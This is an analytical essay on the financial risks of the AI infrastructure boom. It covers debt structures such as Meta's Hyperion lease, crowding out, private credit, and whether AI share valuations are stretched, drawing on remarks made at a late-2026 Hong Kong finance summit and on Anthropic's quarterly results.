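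That leaves $3 billion of owners' money to absorb losses. If the assets are worth 10% less than planned, that money is gone and the lenders bear any further loss. The project also expects to earn only about $1.15 for every dollar it owes in debt payments, so a 13% drop in income would use up the margin.

Meta rents the site through five consecutive leases of four years each. Each time, it must either renew or pay under a guarantee of the site's remaining value. Yet under current accounting rules, Meta may be able to leave both off its balance sheet, apparently because neither is certain enough on its own. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a BIS article from March, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing".

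Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that broadly similar structures have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, and that banks hold about half. He objects that nobody can currently trace who would bear the losses. He does not conclude that AI is a bubble, and he thinks it is too early to call the risk systemic, meaning a threat to the whole financial system.

### Why companies might borrow too much

Roman's argument depends on companies borrowing more than is sensible. The BIS's annual report in June gave a reason why they would. It describes a race in which each company believes that only a few winners will end up with most of the market, so none wants to risk falling behind.

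Suppose five companies compete for a market that they expect to be worth $1 trillion, and each one's share depends on how much it spends. In a standard model of such contests, each spends $160 billion. Together they spend $800 billion and the group comes out $200 billion ahead. No company gains by cutting back alone, because it would lose more in market share than it saved. If the market then turns out to be worth only $500 billion, the group has lost $300 billion. (The numbers are an illustration. The BIS model is more elaborate, but its pessimistic scenario likewise halves the productivity gains.)

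Claudio Irigoyen, global chief economist at Bank of America, made nearly the same argument in Shanghai. He said each company is acting rationally, but since they can't all win, together they are bound to invest too much.

The BIS also compared the boom with the canals of the 1830s, Britain's railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dot-com years. In all four cases, a real technological breakthrough attracted more money than it could repay, and an economy-wide recession followed. Four well-known busts are a small sample, however, and Xiao Yuanqi, deputy head of China's National Financial Regulatory Administration, read the history differently at the summit. He said that nearly every major technological revolution had produced some kind of bubble, but that some never burst and others burst without causing a recession, according to 每日经济新闻 (2026). He expected the market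 to absorb an AI bubble in the long run.

The size of this boom is a reason not to rely on the milder cases. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that AI investment will average 3.6% of American GDP a year, compared with 2.2% for the railways between 1870 and 1890 and 1.1% for the internet and fibre-optic cables. If that investment fell by half, spending would drop by 1.8% of GDP before any knock-on effects, although foreign suppliers of chips and equipment would bear part of the loss.

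### How the strain would spread

The earliest sign would be higher yields. Suppose a company has sold a ten-year, $1,000 bond that pays $50 a year. If it has to offer $60 a year to sell more bonds, nobody will pay $1,000 for the old one, and its price falls to about $926. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Pimco strategist Lotfi Karoui counted six AI bond sales in the past year that were bigger than expected, and the borrower's existing bonds fell by an unusual amount around each announcement. 钛媒体's *Pimco：几无证据显示AI发债会对美国国债产生直接排挤效应* reports that Karoui took this as a sign that investors had not fully anticipated the size or timing of the sales.

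Higher yields hurt borrowers most when they have to replace old debt. AI borrowers are exposed to this because so much of the money goes into equipment with a short life, a problem Tobias Adrian of the IMF had raised in June. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is chips and other computing equipment, $2.2 billion the building and $0.4 billion the power supply. A lender who assumes a 20-year life for the whole data centre is therefore wrong about roughly two-thirds of the cost.

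Lenders can partly protect themselves. When Pimco agreed to anchor a $16 billion financing for an Oracle data centre campus, it insisted on long-term bonds that matched the length of Oracle's lease, according to 金融界's *管理2.3万亿资产的Pimco主导甲骨文160亿AI数据中心融资条款* (2026). The borrower therefore doesn't have to refinance partway through the lease, but the protection lasts only as long as Oracle can pay the rent.

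Private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies without a bank or a public bond sale, could spread the trouble. These loans are hard to sell quickly, yet some funds let investors withdraw money long before the loans fall due. If a fund has $10 billion of loans and $500 million in cash, and its investors ask for $2 billion back, it has to raise the other $1.5 billion by selling loans in a hurry, perhaps at 90 cents on the dollar. Other funds with similar loans then have to value theirs at 90 cents too, which gives their investors a reason to withdraw money.

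Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) reported in June that some lending funds with AI borrowers were already facing withdrawals and selling assets to meet them. Zhang Tao, the chief BIS representative for Asia and the Pacific, said in an interview that a correction could move much faster than past banking crises. Wu (2026) explains in *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* that Zhang was worried about hedge funds and private lenders, which face less supervision than banks.

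The companies that build the data centres are also vulnerable. The BIS noted that engineering and construction contractors have comparatively weak balance sheets. Many expanded to meet demand from AI, and they would still have to repay what they borrowed if the hyperscalers cut back. A fairly modest spending cut by Microsoft or Amazon could therefore bankrupt some of their suppliers, though it would hardly endanger either company.

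### Crowding out

Crowding out means large borrowers take up so much capital that everyone else pays more for it or goes without. Unlike a crash, it could happen while the AI companies are doing well.

In Hong Kong, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, who was otherwise enthusiastic, warned that AI's demand for money might squeeze out good companies with projects unrelated to AI. Xiao raised the same concern in more detail. He called global investment in AI "overly concentrated", according to AsiaOne's *AI investment is becoming overly concentrated, Chinese official says* (2026). He said the investment had increased technology companies' debt and might make them expand too quickly. He said it was also raising borrowing costs for traditional industries, which left them with less to invest and made them more likely to default.

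This can happen without lenders refusing any loans. A cement maker might plan a $100 million plant that would earn 7% a year. If it can borrow the money at 6%, the plant would make $1 million a year after interest. If AI borrowing pushes the rate to 7.5%, the plant would lose $500,000 a year, and the company would drop the plan.

AI investment pushes up prices, especially for industrial goods, but Xiao saw a possible benefit if other industries invest less, because that pulls prices down again. He thought the overall effect on inflation would probably be neutral.

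The evidence that crowding out had begun was thin, and some of the best evidence against one version of it came from Pimco. In August the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* linked AI financing with US government bond yields close to levels last seen before the 2008 crisis. A month later Karoui tested whether AI companies' unexpectedly large bond sales were pushing up those yields. He found little support for the idea in the yields themselves, in the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds, or in the gap between government yields and interest-rate swap rates.

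Xiao and Pick were talking about companies, though, for which the usual measure is the credit spread, the extra yield a company pays compared with the government. Lenders short of money would normally demand a wider spread. According to the BIS report, however, spreads kept narrowing in 2025 even as AI companies sold record amounts of debt. They widened after the Iran war began but soon narrowed again.

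However, spreads wouldn't show it if AI investment raised interest rates for everyone, because the government and the cement maker would both pay more and the gap between them would stay the same. Karoui accepted that AI could raise real interest rates generally in this way, by increasing the demand for investment relative to the supply of savings. AI's large share of new bond sales doesn't necessarily mean that other borrowers are raising less, either. If total sales double and AI companies account for half of them, other borrowers are raising as much as before.

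On balance, crowding out was a reasonable prediction in November 2026, but Xiao said it was already under way, which went further than the published evidence.

### More equity, and stronger banks

Gray did not dispute that AI companies would need enormous sums, but he said they would raise much of the money by selling shares. He mentioned Meta, Google and Oracle raising equity, and SpaceX and Anthropic going public. Selling shares would help lenders, because shareholders lose their money first. If Hyperion's owners had put in $15 billion instead of $3 billion, the assets could lose half their value before the lenders lost anything.

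Even SpaceX's record listing raised only $86.2 billion, or about two weeks' worth of Roman's $2 trillion a year. Companies can easily sell shares when investors are optimistic, but if AI shares fall sharply, they will want to replace debt with equity just when buyers offer the least for it.

Gray made another point that may answer Roman better. He expected the rising cost of capital and some of the current scepticism to slow the pace of investment. If he is right, yields will rise a little, companies will postpone their least promising data centres, and borrowing will level off without a crisis. Roman's prediction depends on this adjustment coming too late or too suddenly. The race that the BIS describes could delay it, since a company afraid of losing the market may keep borrowing at almost any interest rate.

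Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary, said at the Shanghai conference that a collapse caused by lending to AI companies was quite unlikely, because most of the lending comes from large banks with plenty of capital. The less well-capitalised regional banks had stayed out of it. He expected some trouble among other lenders, and perhaps at individual companies, but probably no systemic crisis.

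Knot's remarks at the same conference weaken this somewhat. He said private credit funds get about 30% of their funding from banks, so losses outside the banking system can spread to banks. Irigoyen, who worried about the same links, thought the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 did so much damage because banks had not understood how exposed the major institutions were to one another, and that private credit is now where banks can see such exposures least clearly.

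A rough calculation still supports Rubin's view. If banks hold $700 billion of the debt in structures like Hyperion's, a 10% loss would be $70 billion. JPMorgan alone has earned more than $50 billion in a single year. The loss would have to be several times larger, or concentrated in a few weak banks, to threaten the system.

But the economy can suffer without a banking crisis. Irigoyen thought the greater danger was a fall in share prices, which would make American households feel poorer and spend less. A halt in data centre construction would also directly eliminate jobs and orders. Well-capitalised banks don't prevent either, though they make a recession less likely to turn into something worse.

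### After the summit

A month is far too short to test a five-year forecast, but the early news was bad for Gray's argument about equity. By 24 November Anthropic had gone public and its shares had fallen below their offer price, in a session when an index of chipmakers dropped by more than 8%, according to 东方财富网's *Pimco称AI带来的颠覆性风险提升债券吸引力* (2026). Companies hoping to follow Anthropic can still list after one bad day for chip shares, but they may have to accept a lower price.

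Pimco published its own view at about the same time, saying that the AI boom was making the American economy more vulnerable to shocks and market swings, and that this strengthened the case for US government bonds and other high-quality debt. The advice fits Roman's warning and also suits Pimco's business, which is managing bonds. How well it works depends on which of his triggers comes first. In a euro-area crisis, investors would probably buy US government bonds and push up their price. If the trouble starts with higher US interest rates, those bonds would lose value too. A rise of one percentage point cuts the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 8%.

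## Warnings from Bain Capital and others about AI share prices

John Connaughton of Bain Capital was worried about shareholders, whereas Emmanuel Roman had talked mainly about lenders. Shareholders who pay too much for a company's shares can do badly even if it repays every loan on time. Connaughton said in Hong Kong that AI was in a bubble that might eventually burst, and that some AI companies' valuations were already very high. According to 金融界, he thought the real question was whether those companies could earn high enough returns to justify their valuations.

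The claim is hard to refute because it doesn't specify when ("eventually") or which companies ("some"). There is also a small tension in it, because nobody can be sure the shares are in a bubble if nobody yet knows whether the companies will earn enough. Connaughton presumably thinks they are unlikely to.

His colleague Jonathan Zhu (Zhu Jia in Chinese), who chairs Bain Capital's Greater China business, had applied much the same test in August and sounded calmer. Zhu told Caixin that whether there is a bubble depends on whether companies can meet the market's expectations for putting AI to use. He said large companies would need time to adopt it widely, weak AI companies would fail along the way, and the long-term winners were still unknown.

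Zhu saw one big improvement on the dot-com years. Investors then valued internet companies by counting visitors, many of whom never paid for anything. Now they look at annualised recurring revenue, which is roughly a month's income from continuing customers multiplied by twelve. Caixin Global (2026) reported that this figure had grown at OpenAI from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, and at Anthropic more than tenfold a year. Zhu called this a solid basis for a valuation, but cautioned that fast growth and a competitive edge might not support stable long-term expectations.

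Zhu expected the most valuable companies to be those that build applications rather than those that supply the infrastructure, as happened with the internet. In August, Lisa Wang of the asset manager Franklin Templeton wrote in *AI is fast turning into an asset allocation story* (2026) that investors were questioning "who captures the economics" of AI, not whether it matters.

This is a problem for share prices even if AI makes a lot of money. Suppose AI will produce $100 billion of profit a year, and investors in chipmakers, in model developers and in application companies each expect their companies to earn $50 billion of it. Each group's expectation may be plausible on its own, but together they have paid for $150 billion of profit, which is $50 billion more than AI will produce.

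Claudio Irigoyen of Bank of America said in October that when AI investment slows, the market will have to work out whether some companies have stopped competing or customers want less AI than everyone assumed. Fewer competitors would benefit the remaining companies' shareholders, but lower demand would hurt nearly all of them. Irigoyen said nobody knew whether current valuations were reasonable, but he was sure that an adjustment would come at some point, justified or not, 证券时报 reported.

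### How much growth the prices assume

Daniel Pinto of JPMorgan was bullish on AI, but he expected a "positive, slow curve" that "may not be as steep as the market is pricing", according to AsiaOne. He thought this could lead to a correction, which might spread to other highly valued companies as the industry adjusted its expectations.

Modest differences in growth matter because growth compounds. Take a company with $10 billion of revenue today. Suppose that in five years it keeps 25% of its revenue as profit, and that investors then pay 20 times that profit for the whole company. The last column converts this into a value today, for an investor who requires a return of 10% a year:

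| Growth per year | Revenue after five years | Profit after five years | Value after five years | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $105 billion | $26 billion | $524 billion | $326 billion |
| 40% | $54 billion | $13 billion | $269 billion | $167 billion |

With 40% growth, revenue still rises more than fivefold, but the company is worth only about half what an investor expecting 60% would have paid. So Pinto could be bullish on AI and still expect a correction without contradiction. The loss could be even larger, because investors usually pay a lower multiple for slower growth. If the multiple also dropped from 20 to 15, the company would be worth only $125 billion today.

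But slower growth may just mean the revenue comes later. Growing at 40%, the company reaches $105 billion of revenue after seven years instead of five. If its prospects are then as good as the faster company's would have been, it is worth about $270 billion today, only 17% less than $326 billion. AI valuations therefore depend a lot on whether revenue will be late or permanently lower than investors expect.

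OpenAI's revenue gives some support to both sides. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months. That is still close to or more than double the 2025 figure. But revenue that triples every year grows by about 20% every two months, so a flat autumn is a noticeable break from the earlier trend. OpenAI said it was growing rapidly.

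The September and November figures for OpenAI's revenue are only two months apart and are not directly comparable. Many news reports in September put the company's revenue at $70 billion. Axios later explained that this figure included an upward adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Comparing it with the November figures would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's revenue had collapsed.

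OpenAI's valuation had reached $1 trillion by August, according to Caixin Global. That is 20 times its November revenue. To earn a buyer at that price 10% a year, OpenAI would need about $322 billion of revenue in five years, assuming the same profit margin and multiple as in the table. Its revenue would have to grow by about 45% a year, which is well below its past rate but hard to sustain for five years from such a large base.

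The profit margin is an even bigger assumption. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. If OpenAI sells new shares to cover such losses, existing shareholders will own a smaller part of whatever it eventually earns. Caixin reported in a headline on the day of the summit that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue kept surging while its operating profit turned into a loss. Zhu was right that these companies have real revenue, unlike many in 1999, but Connaughton asked about returns, which cannot be judged from the revenue figures.

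### Whether customers are adopting AI fast enough

Jody Jonsson of the asset manager Capital Group said AI companies expected customers to adopt and pay for the technology faster than they were doing so. If she is right, this would be a reason for the slower growth Pinto expected.

Georges Elhedery, chief executive of HSBC, had made a similar point at the 2025 summit in Hong Kong. He said that consumers were not yet ready to pay for AI and that companies were cautious because the promised productivity gains had not appeared on a large scale. He expected real revenue to arrive "probably later than the expectations of investors", according to Asianet Newsable.

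The University of Hong Kong's *AI Adoption Survey* (2026) found that nearly all companies surveyed in mainland China and Hong Kong used AI, but mostly in experiments or at an early stage. Only a small proportion had expanded their projects enough to affect profits meaningfully. Nearly half of the executives said returns had fallen short of expectations.

This fits Jonsson's view, but it's weaker evidence than it looks. The survey came out in January, so it describes how companies were using the tools of 2025. It also covers customers in only one part of the world, while the largest AI companies are American. And returns may have been disappointing because expectations were too high. HKU partly blamed over-optimistic business cases and poor measurement of results.

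At a conference in Hong Kong in 2024, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, gave the usual reply to early adoption figures. He said new technology takes longer than people expect and then spreads faster than they thought possible, OODA Loop reported. Suppose 3% of companies have reorganised their work around AI and that share doubles every year. It would be 6% after one year, which looks like failure, but 48% after four years.

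HKU's findings give this reply some support. The main obstacles were old organisational structures, a lack of skilled people and inconsistent execution. Companies can fix all of these, though slowly. Semafor quoted John Waldron, the president of Goldman Sachs, making a similar point in October 2025, when he said the technology would "move much faster than firms like ours". Most of the executives in the survey also planned to increase their AI budgets over the next three years, though companies can cut budgets quickly in a recession.

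Summers's rule is easiest to apply after the fact. A technology that is about to take off can have the same early adoption figures as one that never will, and people mostly remember the first kind. Summers also sat on OpenAI's board when he said this. His rule is a good reason not to treat low adoption as proof that AI will fail, but it doesn't help investors predict when AI adoption will take off.

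How much customers will pay also matters. The consultancy Bain & Company (not Bain Capital) estimated that the industry would need about $2 trillion of new revenue by 2030 to meet the demand for computing profitably. Anne Hoecker, a partner at the consultancy, said in City AM's *‘The AI bubble won’t pop’, says Bain & Company tech expert* that she expected more than half of this to come from making companies more efficient and about $800 billion from new kinds of business.

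That leaves about $1.2 trillion in revenue to come from efficiency, but AI companies can collect only part of what their customers save, since nobody will pay $100 million for software that saves them $100 million. If customers paid half of what they saved, they would have to save $2.4 trillion to provide that revenue. If competition among AI companies pushed prices down, the savings would have to be larger still.

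### Why heavy spending makes delay expensive

Jenny Johnson runs Franklin Templeton, which manages $1.8 trillion (Cranny, 2026, *Franklin Templeton's Jenny Johnson*). She thought the AI investment cycle might already have gone too far because the big technology platforms, which used to need little capital and produce plenty of cash, now have to build and replace enormous amounts of equipment.

Revenue growth is therefore worth less than it used to be. Suppose two hypothetical companies each add $10 billion of yearly revenue and $4 billion of yearly running costs. The first, an old-style software platform, needs $5 billion of new equipment, and the second, which sells AI services, needs $30 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs the first company $1 billion a year and the second $6 billion. The first makes a profit of $5 billion a year on its new business, and the second breaks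 even.

The hyperscalers' capex was growing faster than their operating cash flow, which supports Johnson's premise but doesn't establish that their shares are too expensive. A business that needs a lot of capital can still be very profitable, partly because the cost keeps competitors out, and the hyperscalers' shares had already become much cheaper relative to profits by July.

Heavy spending also makes delays more harmful. In the earlier example, waiting two more years for the revenue reduced the company's value by only 17%. But if a company spends $10 billion on chips that last five years and the customers arrive two years late, it has three years instead of five to earn the money back, so it needs $3.3 billion a year instead of $2 billion. A software company could have waited, but slow adoption of the kind Jonsson described may mean that an AI company never earns back the cost of a whole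 generation of chips.

Johnson had recommended some AI investments a few weeks earlier. On 9 October, according to 东方财富网, she said that big technology companies' short-term debt offered an opportunity because the companies had strong cash flow and balance sheets, but that holders of their long-term debt faced more uncertainty from technological change. Her views on debt and shares are reasonably consistent, because a lender due to be repaid in two years can rely on the cash the company earns today, while a shareholder needs the new data centres to make money.

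### What nobody can estimate

Peng Zhao of Citadel Securities was less willing than the others to say which way prices were wrong. He told the summit that investors had very limited ability to know what AI would do or how much revenue it would bring in, because they had never seen anything like it. He attributed the recent volatility to "the sudden realisation that we can only know so much", rather than to a sudden loss of faith in the technology.

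Uncertainty about a company's growth can justify a higher share price. Suppose a company with $10 billion of revenue will certainly grow by 50% a year. After five years it will have revenue of $76 billion. Now suppose instead that it is equally likely to grow by 20% a year or by 80% a year. After five years it will have either $25 billion or $189 billion, and the average of the two is $107 billion, which is 41% higher than $76 billion. An investor might sensibly pay more for the uncertain company, though probably not 41% more, since most people want some reward for taking a risk.

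If growth then turns out to be 20%, shares bought at a price based on that average lose more than three-quarters of their value. This would look like a burst bubble, even though the buyers had made no mistake. Zhao's argument therefore explains why AI shares swing so much, but it doesn't show that they are too expensive.

Howard Marks of Oaktree developed a similar idea a week after the summit in *A Layman Thinks About AI*, a memo dated 11 November. He considered an investor who has to be right about the economy, an industry, a company and the market. With a 60% chance of being right about each, the investor has only a 13% chance of being right about all four. For AI, Marks listed six things to judge: how the technology develops, the demand for computing, the structure of competition, who benefits, whether financing is available, and the timing of it all. At 60% each, the chance of getting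 all six right is about 5%.

The true figure is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the six are independent. Strong demand for computing would make financing easier to find, and better technology would help both. An investor can also be wrong about one or two of the six and still make money. Marks thought AI was too important for investors to ignore, and that they had to decide how much risk to take without knowing the answer.

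### A crowded trade

Marks gave a milder warning than Connaughton. In comments that 金融界 reported alongside the summit speeches, he called AI an overcrowded trade, one that so many people already hold that there may be few buyers left when they want to sell. He also said that doubts about AI were growing and that falling technology shares were making investors reconsider the risks. On 2 November he had called the more cautious mood very healthy, according to 新浪财经, and in October he had denied that the market was in a true bubble.

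Doubt seems to have been spreading well before the summit. In August, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reported that three regulatory bodies had named AI as a threat to financial stability: the international Financial Stability Board; FINRA, which oversees American brokers; and OSFI, Canada's banking supervisor. Their concerns included stretched valuations and growing borrowing by small investors. The financial and existential risks of AI were the main concerns of investors and policymakers at two conferences in Singapore on 7 October, according to Reuters' *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026).

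Crowding is harder to measure. On 24 November, Stephen Dover, a strategist at Franklin Templeton, said that nearly all investors were probably overweight AI, 新浪财经 reported. Taken literally, this is almost impossible, because being overweight normally means holding more of something than its share of the market. Investors as a group own exactly the market, so some investors' overweight positions must be offset by others' underweight ones. Dover may have meant that most people now hold more AI shares than they would have chosen, because the companies have grown so large.

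How well investors understand AI shares may matter more than how many are buying them. Hock Tan, chief executive of Broadcom, said the boom had attracted investors who had no idea what they were buying and behaved as if they were in a casino, according to 华尔街见闻. Broadcom sells AI chips, so Tan had little reason to talk the boom down.

Borrowing is dangerous in a crowded trade because it can force investors to sell when prices fall, while those who used only savings can wait. Someone who buys $100 of shares with $50 of borrowed money has only $20 left after a 30% fall. The broker may then demand more cash or sell the shares, which pushes the price down further and puts other borrowers at risk of the same forced sale.

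### Dependence on a few companies

The largest technology companies make up so much of the American market that many people who have never chosen an AI share have money in them. Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft alone account for about 21% of the S&P 500, so someone with $10,000 in a fund that follows the index has about $2,100 in those three companies. If their shares fell by 40% and the rest of the index did not move, the fund would lose about 8.4%.

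This is only a rough measure of exposure to AI, because Apple sells mostly phones and the three companies don't include Amazon, Alphabet or Meta, which are spending heavily on AI. Fortune (2025) quoted a broader estimate by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan's asset management arm that AI-related shares had produced 75% of the S&P 500's returns, 80% of its earnings growth and 90% of its capital spending growth since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

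The 80% share of profit growth is evidence against a bubble, though people often cite the 75% share of returns as a sign of one. A group of companies that produces most of the growth in profits should produce most of the returns too. In the same article, Kelly Bogdanova of the bank RBC gave some evidence for a bubble, noting that the technology sector's share of the market's value had risen well above its share of profits since late 2022. Cembalest and Bogdanova were counting different groups of companies, so both can be right.

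The 90% figure is the more worrying one. Those companies' capital spending is revenue for the companies that supply their data centres with chips, cables and cooling equipment. If a handful of hyperscalers cut spending together, their suppliers would lose sales just as the hyperscalers' own shares were probably falling. An index fund owns both, so holding 500 companies protects investors less than it might seem to.

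Asset managers at the investors' forum on 4 November recommended more varied and selective portfolios and credited AI investment with keeping the economy robust, according to METROHK's *資產管理領袖：投資組合將更趨多元及揀擇* (2026). The portfolio advice is sensible for any one investor, but it can't work for everyone at once, because somebody has to own the shares that others sell.

### Share prices after the summit

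Share prices moved sharply in both directions in the three weeks after the speeches. Newly listed Anthropic fell below its offer price in a sell-off, and technology shares had rebounded by 24 November. 新浪财经 attributed the rebound to Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia, which has little to do with how quickly customers are adopting AI.

Swings like these would be expected if Zhao is right. They are much weaker evidence about Pinto's view, because the Nasdaq 100 had reportedly entered a correction before he spoke, and interest rates or the war could have caused a further fall as easily as lower growth forecasts. A better test of Pinto's view would be whether analysts cut their revenue forecasts for AI companies and the shares fell in response.

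Connaughton's question will take years to answer, but Anthropic's listing should make it easier to follow. Before the listing, the valuations of both model developers that Zhu discussed came from infrequent private deals involving a small number of investors. Anthropic now has a share price that changes every day, and as a listed company it must publish its profits or losses every quarter.

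## The case for continued growth from Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone

David Solomon, Ted Pick and Jon Gray all expected AI investment to keep growing, but each added a warning. Solomon and Pick spoke together about the outlook for global markets.

Scott Nuttall, co-chief executive of the private equity firm KKR, cannot be counted among the defenders of AI share prices on the evidence of 파이낸셜뉴스's *월가 수장들, 기업 실적·AI 수요에 기대* (2026). The South Korean newspaper report on the summit mentions him in connection with investment opportunities in South Korea, China and elsewhere in Asia.

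### Solomon: markets will fund strong companies

Solomon said that AI was driving a new technology supercycle, an unusually long period of growth, and that investors were still willing to pay for it, according to 金融界. He expected volatility. Strong companies with "good stories" could still raise capital despite the recent turmoil, he said, AsiaOne reported. But he said "we'll get things wrong" and that some investors would pick badly and lose money, and he advised investors to diversify.

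Suppose an investor puts $100 into each of ten AI companies. Seven fail, two return the original $100, and one grows tenfold. The investor ends up with $1,200, a 20% gain. But if buyers had already pushed up the winner's price so that it grew only fivefold, the investor would be left with $700. Diversification helps people who can't tell which companies will win, but it is little use if the whole group is too expensive, which was John Connaughton's worry.

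Solomon's claim about funding is hard to disprove, because a company that can't raise money soon stops looking strong. But it implies that investors are being selective, and there was some sign of that before the summit, when lenders had become nervous about CoreWeave while Alphabet went ahead with its bond sale.

### Pick: $10 trillion to $15 trillion of spending

Pick called AI the biggest economic change since the internet and thought capital spending on AI could reach $10 trillion to $15 trillion. In a video of the speeches that 香港中通社 published with Chinese subtitles, he called this range wide but not unreasonable. He compared AI to a baseball game in the second of its nine innings and suggested thinking about it over 7, 10 or 12 years.

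The choice of period matters a lot. Spending $15 trillion over 7 years would mean $2.1 trillion a year, nearly three times what the big technology companies are spending in 2026. Spending $10 trillion over 12 years would mean about $830 billion a year, slightly more than they are spending in 2026.

Morgan Stanley Research, part of Pick's own bank, expects the five largest American technology companies to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026, $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028, according to the broker E*TRADE, which Morgan Stanley owns. If annual spending then stayed flat, their total from 2026 onward would pass $10 trillion in 2033 and $15 trillion in 2037. So Pick's range doesn't require extraordinary growth, provided he meant the longer periods. S&P's outside forecast is roughly the same size, at more than $7 trillion by 2030.

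But a forecast of spending doesn't show that the spending will be profitable. Roman used almost the same number, $10 trillion of financing in five years, as a warning. Pick also said in the video that AI has to produce lasting gains in efficiency, and his optimism depends on that.

The baseball comparison also needs some care, because a technology's shares can be overpriced even when the technology is at an early stage. In early 2000 the internet was in its second inning too, in the sense that most of its eventual users and profits were still to come, but people who bought technology shares then lost heavily.

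Pick's warnings were mostly about markets: a possible correction in American shares, and the risk of AI crowding out other good companies.

### Gray: demand is ahead of supply

AsiaOne quotes Gray as saying that demand for computing power was "running well ahead of supply", which gave him "a lot of comfort". In the video he explains that spending on AI models had grown 20-fold in a year because customers were making money from using them to create content, deal with the public and write software. Meanwhile, he says, construction costs were rising, and sites, permits, chips, electricity and financing were getting harder to obtain.

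The 20-fold figure seems too high for the market as a whole. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier, and OpenAI's nearly tripled. Their combined revenue grew between five and six times. Gray may have had a narrower group of customers in mind.

He also said that some scepticism was healthy, but that investors could make the opposite mistake and underestimate how far AI would raise productivity and change the behaviour of companies and consumers. This is a fair point, since an investor who dismisses AI may miss the gains and may also be left holding companies that it damages, such as the software firms whose shares slumped in the first half of 2026. But it doesn't establish which mistake the market was making in November.

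The main gap in Gray's argument is between a shortage today and a return over the whole life of the equipment. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years, and earns $12,000 a year after running costs for as long as computing power is scarce. Once supply catches up, its earnings halve every year. The last column shows what the chip is worth at the start to an owner who requires 10% a year:

| How long the shortage lasts | Earnings over five years | Value at the start |
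|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $23,250 | $19,600 |
| 2 years | $34,500 | $28,300 |
| 3 years | $45,000 | $35,800 |
| 5 years | $60,000 | $45,500 |

The owner needs the shortage to last more than two years. In the first year, all four cases look the same.

Bob Prince, chairman and co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, raised this problem at the summit. He agreed with Gray that demand still exceeded supply. But he said companies were building with long-term money without knowing what demand would be when the new capacity arrived, which is how investment cycles usually go wrong. Bridgewater estimated that by 2028 there would be five to six times as much capacity for running AI models as in mid-2026, with chips 2.5 times as efficient and algorithms twice as efficient. Multiplied together, these would make the effective supply of computing 25 to 30 times larger, and Prince used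 the higher figure.

For the shortage to last until the middle of 2028, demand would have to grow almost as much, by a factor of about 5.5 a year for two years. Some of that growth will come automatically, because people use more computing when it gets cheaper. But the owners of older chips may not benefit much, because better chips compete with theirs, even though better algorithms make old chips more productive too.

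### Anthropic's third quarter

The arguments from Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone all depend on demand for AI being real, capital staying available, and the companies that pay for the equipment keeping enough of the productivity gains to earn a return.

The best new evidence on all of this came from Anthropic, which filed to go public on 26 October and added its third-quarter results on 2 November, the day before the main summit. The figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026):

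| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | profit of $974 million | loss of $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Demand on this scale is real. A year earlier, Anthropic had taken in $1.4 billion in a quarter. Most of the revenue came from customers paying for the amount of data the models process, and a smaller part came from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Payment by use is better evidence of demand than a subscription, because subscribers may keep paying when they hardly use the product.

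Growth slowed a great deal, but from an extreme rate. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still multiply by 4.7 in a year, not far below the 5.5 that Prince's estimate of supply implies. However, that is the growth rate of one of the most successful AI companies, and OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat in October and November. Revenue also understates the growth in computing, since Anthropic was cutting its prices. Anthropic's prospectus says the company does not expect to keep growing at comparable rates. It also says the company cannot promise to grow "at all", which means little because companies routinely include such warnings for legal reasons.

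The operating loss looks worse than it was because it includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. The adjusted margin of 15% is higher because it also leaves out the shares that Anthropic gives its staff as pay. That adjustment is more questionable, because those shares reduce other shareholders' stakes in the company.

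Even less of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year was a loss of cash. Most of it arose because the company's rising value made its convertible notes worth more. These notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $10 billion this way and the shares the lenders can claim rise in value to $30 billion, it may have to record a $20 billion loss.

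The more serious problem was the cost of computing. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the quarter on short-term agreements for computing power, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. If it had paid 11% less for those agreements, it would have had no operating loss.

This supports Gray's claim of a shortage, because a company only pays such a premium when it can't get enough capacity elsewhere. It also shows that data centre owners were benefiting, since high computing prices raise their profits and reduce those of the AI developers that rent from them. When supply catches up, the advantage should shift to the developers. Investors who buy both kinds of company because of the shortage are therefore making bets that partly offset each other.

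### Order backlogs and the customers behind them

The usual evidence that demand will last is the hyperscalers' backlog of cloud orders, which had grown by about $750 billion in two quarters, as BCA's more optimistic strategists pointed out in July. A backlog is stronger evidence than a forecast because customers have signed contracts. It also partly addresses the objection about the chip. If a customer has agreed to a fixed price for five years, the chip's owner gets $12,000 a year even if the market price collapses in the third year.

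But then the customer bears the risk. As of 30 September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, another $377.7 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045.

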